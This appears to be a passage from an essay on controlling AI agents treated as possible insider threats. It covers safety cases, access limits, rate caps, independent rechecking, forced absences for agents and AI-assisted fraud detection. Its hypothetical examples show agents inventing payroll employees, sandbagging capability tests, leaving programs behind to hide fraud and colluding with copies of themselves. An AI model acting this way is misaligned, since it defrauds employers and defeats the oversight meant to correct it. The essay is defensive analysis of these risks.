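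The evidence suggests that the models of late 2026 are often capable enough to get past software barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better where the barrier is a locked room, a shortage of materials or a person with something to lose.

### Is a model safe if it isn't capable enough to do serious harm?

An employer might decide that an agent doesn't need tight restrictions because it couldn't do much damage. AI developers have used a more formal version of this argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could justify the claim that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and one way is to show that the system is unable to cause one. The developer decides which outcomes would be unacceptable, works out what abilities the system would need to cause them, and tests whether it has those abilities.

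If the argument succeeds, developers don't need to know the model's goals, just as an employer can tolerate not knowing a payroll clerk's motives. This is a great advantage because nobody can reliably inspect a model's goals. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need other arguments as models improve. A developer could argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing a catastrophe, or that it can be trusted not to try. For much more powerful systems, they suggest relying on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

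It is hard to establish from failed tests that a model can't do something. Suppose a model fails all 50 independent attempts at a particular kind of sabotage. Its true chance of success could still be nearly 6% per attempt, because a model with that success rate would have about a 5% chance of failing all 50. At that rate, if it could try 20 times at work without anyone noticing, it would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

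The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can in the tests and has the same tools in them as it will have at work. A model might hold back, or its employer might later give it better software or let it run many instances. And a model's failure at one kind of harm is weak evidence that it would fail at another, since models' abilities are so uneven. Kapoor and Narayanan think they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking partly because they paid too little attention to this unevenness.

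Anthropic has relied less on its models' inability to do harm as the models have improved. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make weapons, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published that October, Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. But it did not consider this enough on its own, so it also assessed whether the model had dangerous goals and examined the most plausible routes to harm one by one.

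The leading developers now act as if their best models may be capable of dangerous hacking. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's more secure research environments for GPT-6 Astra both rely on controlling access, not on the model lacking skill.

The argument is still plausible for some other harms, such as a fraud that an agent would have to keep up for years without help. Models remain unreliable at long, messy work, and their skills are uneven enough that one weak step could ruin the plan. But an employer would have to reconsider with every new model, because it may bring a more sudden jump in skill than a human employee could make.

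### Narrow access, caps and repeated work

An employer could require a person to approve everything an AI agent does. Narayanan and Kapoor think this usually fails, because it removes much of the benefit of automation. Either the approver starts approving actions without checking them, or the employer loses business to a less careful competitor. The employer therefore needs measures that limit an agent without requiring a person to review all its work.

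The first is narrow access, which means giving the agent only what its task requires. Before granting a permission, the employer should consider everything the agent could do with it, including things nobody intends. An agent that can correct bank details, for example, can also redirect the whole firm's wages. A payroll agent could be allowed to propose corrections but not make them, and the employer could remove its access to last year's records once the accounts were finished.

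Narrow access limits the harm an agent can do, however skilled and tireless it is, as long as the barriers hold, but it takes work to maintain. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rising From the Ashes* that the access rules supplied with most operating systems are either too permissive or too complicated to adapt, and that operators often switch them off or bypass them. They suggest that AI agents could write rules tailored to each system. A person should still approve those rules, because otherwise one agent could decide how much another may do.

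Employers also lose some of the benefit of AI if they restrict it too much. An agent that can see payroll, holiday and expenses records together may spot mistakes that three separate agents would miss. Dividing the work among separate agents is safer only if they can't share what they know. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared what they knew through their message board.

The second measure is to cap how much an agent can do in a given time. Suppose the payroll clerk's firm hires 20 people in a typical month and caps the agent at 25 additions to the payroll a month. The agent could add five fake employees a month without exceeding the cap. If each is paid £2,000 a month, it would steal £10,000 in the first month, £20,000 in the second and £780,000 over a year.

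The cap slows the theft, but the employer still needs a separate check to end it. If team leaders compared the payroll with their own lists of staff every three months, the agent would steal £60,000 before the first check. The employer could also limit the number of new starters on the payroll whom nobody else has verified. A limit of 30 would keep the agent to at most 30 undetected invented employees at a time, about as many as the clerk could maintain in her spare time.

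A cap has to cover all the agent's instances together. If each instance could add 25 new starters, 200 instances could add 5,000. A spending cap also helps, because extra instances cost money to run. But the cost of honest work varies so much that a spending cap is hard to set. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day. A limit a little above that would have stopped the heaviest users, who needed nearly ten times as much.

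Caps work badly against harms that need only one small action. An agent could leak a company's most valuable technique in a single paragraph. A delay may be more useful. For example, an employer could hold payments to any new bank account for several days. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend designing systems so that people can reverse an agent's actions, but nobody can take back a secret once it has reached a competitor.

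The third measure is to have an independent party redo some of the work, not just review it. If an agent adds invented employees to a payroll, a reviewer who reads it sees a plausible list of names and amounts, but someone who recalculates it from signed contracts will find that those employees have no contracts.

The independent party has to get the original documents from a source other than the agent, and the agent shouldn't know in advance which work the party will redo. AI can make redoing work cheap enough to recalculate an entire payroll every month. Research is harder because repeating a six-month project may cost as much as the original, so the organisation might repeat only the experiments that most affect its decisions.

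If an AI system redoes the work, it should be a different model. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of false entries. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If the second checker is a copy that makes the same mistakes as the first, 20% get past both, the same as with one checker. Real copies probably fall in between, and two companies' models may also share mistakes if they were trained on similar material.

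### How to send an AI agent on leave

The Federal Reserve's guidance on required absences assumes that a wrongdoer usually has to be present to keep a fraud hidden. An AI agent never goes on holiday, but its employer can impose an absence. For the agent that runs the firm's payroll, it could do so in five steps:

1. **Choose the dates without telling the agent.** The absence should last until all its pending work has come due, which for payroll means at least one full monthly run and enough time for people to query their payslips. A clerk has to know when her holiday is and can prepare for it. An agent doesn't, as long as nobody puts the dates in a calendar or email that it can read.
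2. **Stop the agent.** This includes every instance doing the job and any tasks that it has scheduled for later.
3. **Cut its access separately.** The employer should disable the agent's accounts and change every password it has used. Otherwise a program it left behind could keep the false records consistent, much as some former employees got back in with passwords that nobody had changed.
4. **Give its open work to a person or a different AI system.** The replacement should work from contracts, bank records and employees' questions. It can read the agent's notes as evidence but should not follow them as instructions, for the same reason that the clerk's colleagues shouldn't take instructions from her while she is away.
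5. **Investigate anything the replacement can't explain before restoring access.** Somebody outside the payroll department should decide whether the agent can return, and it should get back only the permissions it still needs.

In a related recommendation, Pistillo and colleagues say government agencies should define in advance what behaviour would disqualify a model from access, and have clear procedures for containing the model, revoking its authority and carrying out a formal review.

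If the agent had invented 30 employees, questions about them would now go to a replacement that had no cover stories. Replacing the agent should work at least as well as replacing a human fraudster, because the employer can keep the agent away from the work completely. It would not help with wrongdoing that needs no further effort to keep going. If the agent had already sent the staff's bank details to a criminal, for instance, its replacement might find nothing wrong.

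Covering for an AI agent is likely to cost more than covering for a person on holiday. An agent running around the clock works 336 hours in two weeks, as many as a person works in more than eight 40-hour weeks, and it may also work faster, so one temporary clerk couldn't keep up. The employer could give the clerk only the riskiest work, such as new starters and changes to bank details, and have a different AI system do the rest.

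Somebody also has to know how to do the job. Martin and Mercer describe a concern about "enfeeblement", the gradual loss of skills that people have handed over to machines, and note that such worries are at least as old as Socrates. But if AI has run a firm's payroll for five years, there may be nobody left who would recognise a suspicious entry. Regular absences by the AI would give a few people a reason to stay in practice.

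An employer could restart the job with a fresh instance of the same model. That would be quick and cost little, and it could help if something in the first instance's history, such as a misleading document, had made it go wrong. The new instance would not have read that document and might detect that the records made no sense.

But if the problem came from the model's training, the new instance would probably have the same goals as the old one. It might recognise what the old one was doing and continue, even if the two had never been in contact. Even if it meant no harm, it would tend to overlook the same things. Replacing an AI agent with its copy is therefore a weaker check than having a colleague cover for a clerk on holiday, since the employer can expect the colleague to have different interests and a different way of working.

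### What defenders gain from AI

Defenders can also use AI's broad skills and long working hours. Ciocarlie and colleagues list 16 security tasks that organisations have neglected or done poorly, often because they take too much work or too many specialists. One is detecting malicious insiders, which they classify as laborious, complex, hard to do quickly enough and different in every organisation. They argue that AI agents have "cognitive stamina" and can apply the same standards to the last record as to the first. They mostly describe what AI could do and do not measure its performance.

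The FBI had a record of Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name, and an AI system could have read each entry the same day. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that AI agents could examine new contributors to free software and everything they submit. Such checks might have helped the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils.

Somebody still has to investigate what the AI system flags. Suppose it reads a million staff actions a day, ten of which are part of a fraud. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand honest actions. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. If they could investigate 50 a day, chosen at random, they would find a real one about every two days. That may be soon enough to stop a fraud that lasts for years, but probably not a theft that takes an afternoon.

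If the system wrongly flagged only one honest action in 100,000, staff would get about 19 alerts a day and could investigate them all. Accuracy therefore matters more than reading speed once AI can read everything. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in were often unreliable, which suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem.

AI can also remove some of the software flaws that would let an agent widen its own access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

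A proof covers every case within its terms, including those that ordinary testing never tries. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the programs are safe in other ways or with larger inputs.

A proof that a program works correctly doesn't show whether someone is using it honestly, which is the bigger gap for insider risk. Flawless payroll software would still pay an invented employee, because it is designed to pay everyone on the list. Flawless software would also carry out the ordinary commands that most known human insiders relied on.

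### Does defence gain as much as attack?

The history of automated bug-finding gives some support for optimism. For years, programmers have used tools, including "fuzzers", that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Defenders could also repair the flaws they found.

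Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes were painful. When computer viruses and worms first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies still have weak defences. An attacker can also start using a new AI model immediately, while an organisation may need months to adopt it. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan considered it plausible but not certain that AI agents would tip the balance towards attackers.

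Defenders may be unable to use the best models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models against the agents attacking it and had to use Chinese ones. Frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance to share open security tools. Restrictions meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers can weaken defenders too, unless developers arrange access for defenders in advance.

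A company knows its own systems and can examine them from within, which gives it an advantage over an outside hacker, but a malicious insider can often do the same. A payroll agent may know the payroll records better than the auditor does. If both use equally capable models, the auditor's main advantage is the authority to demand documents from other departments, freeze payments and have the agent switched off, provided the employer hasn't given the agent the power to refuse.
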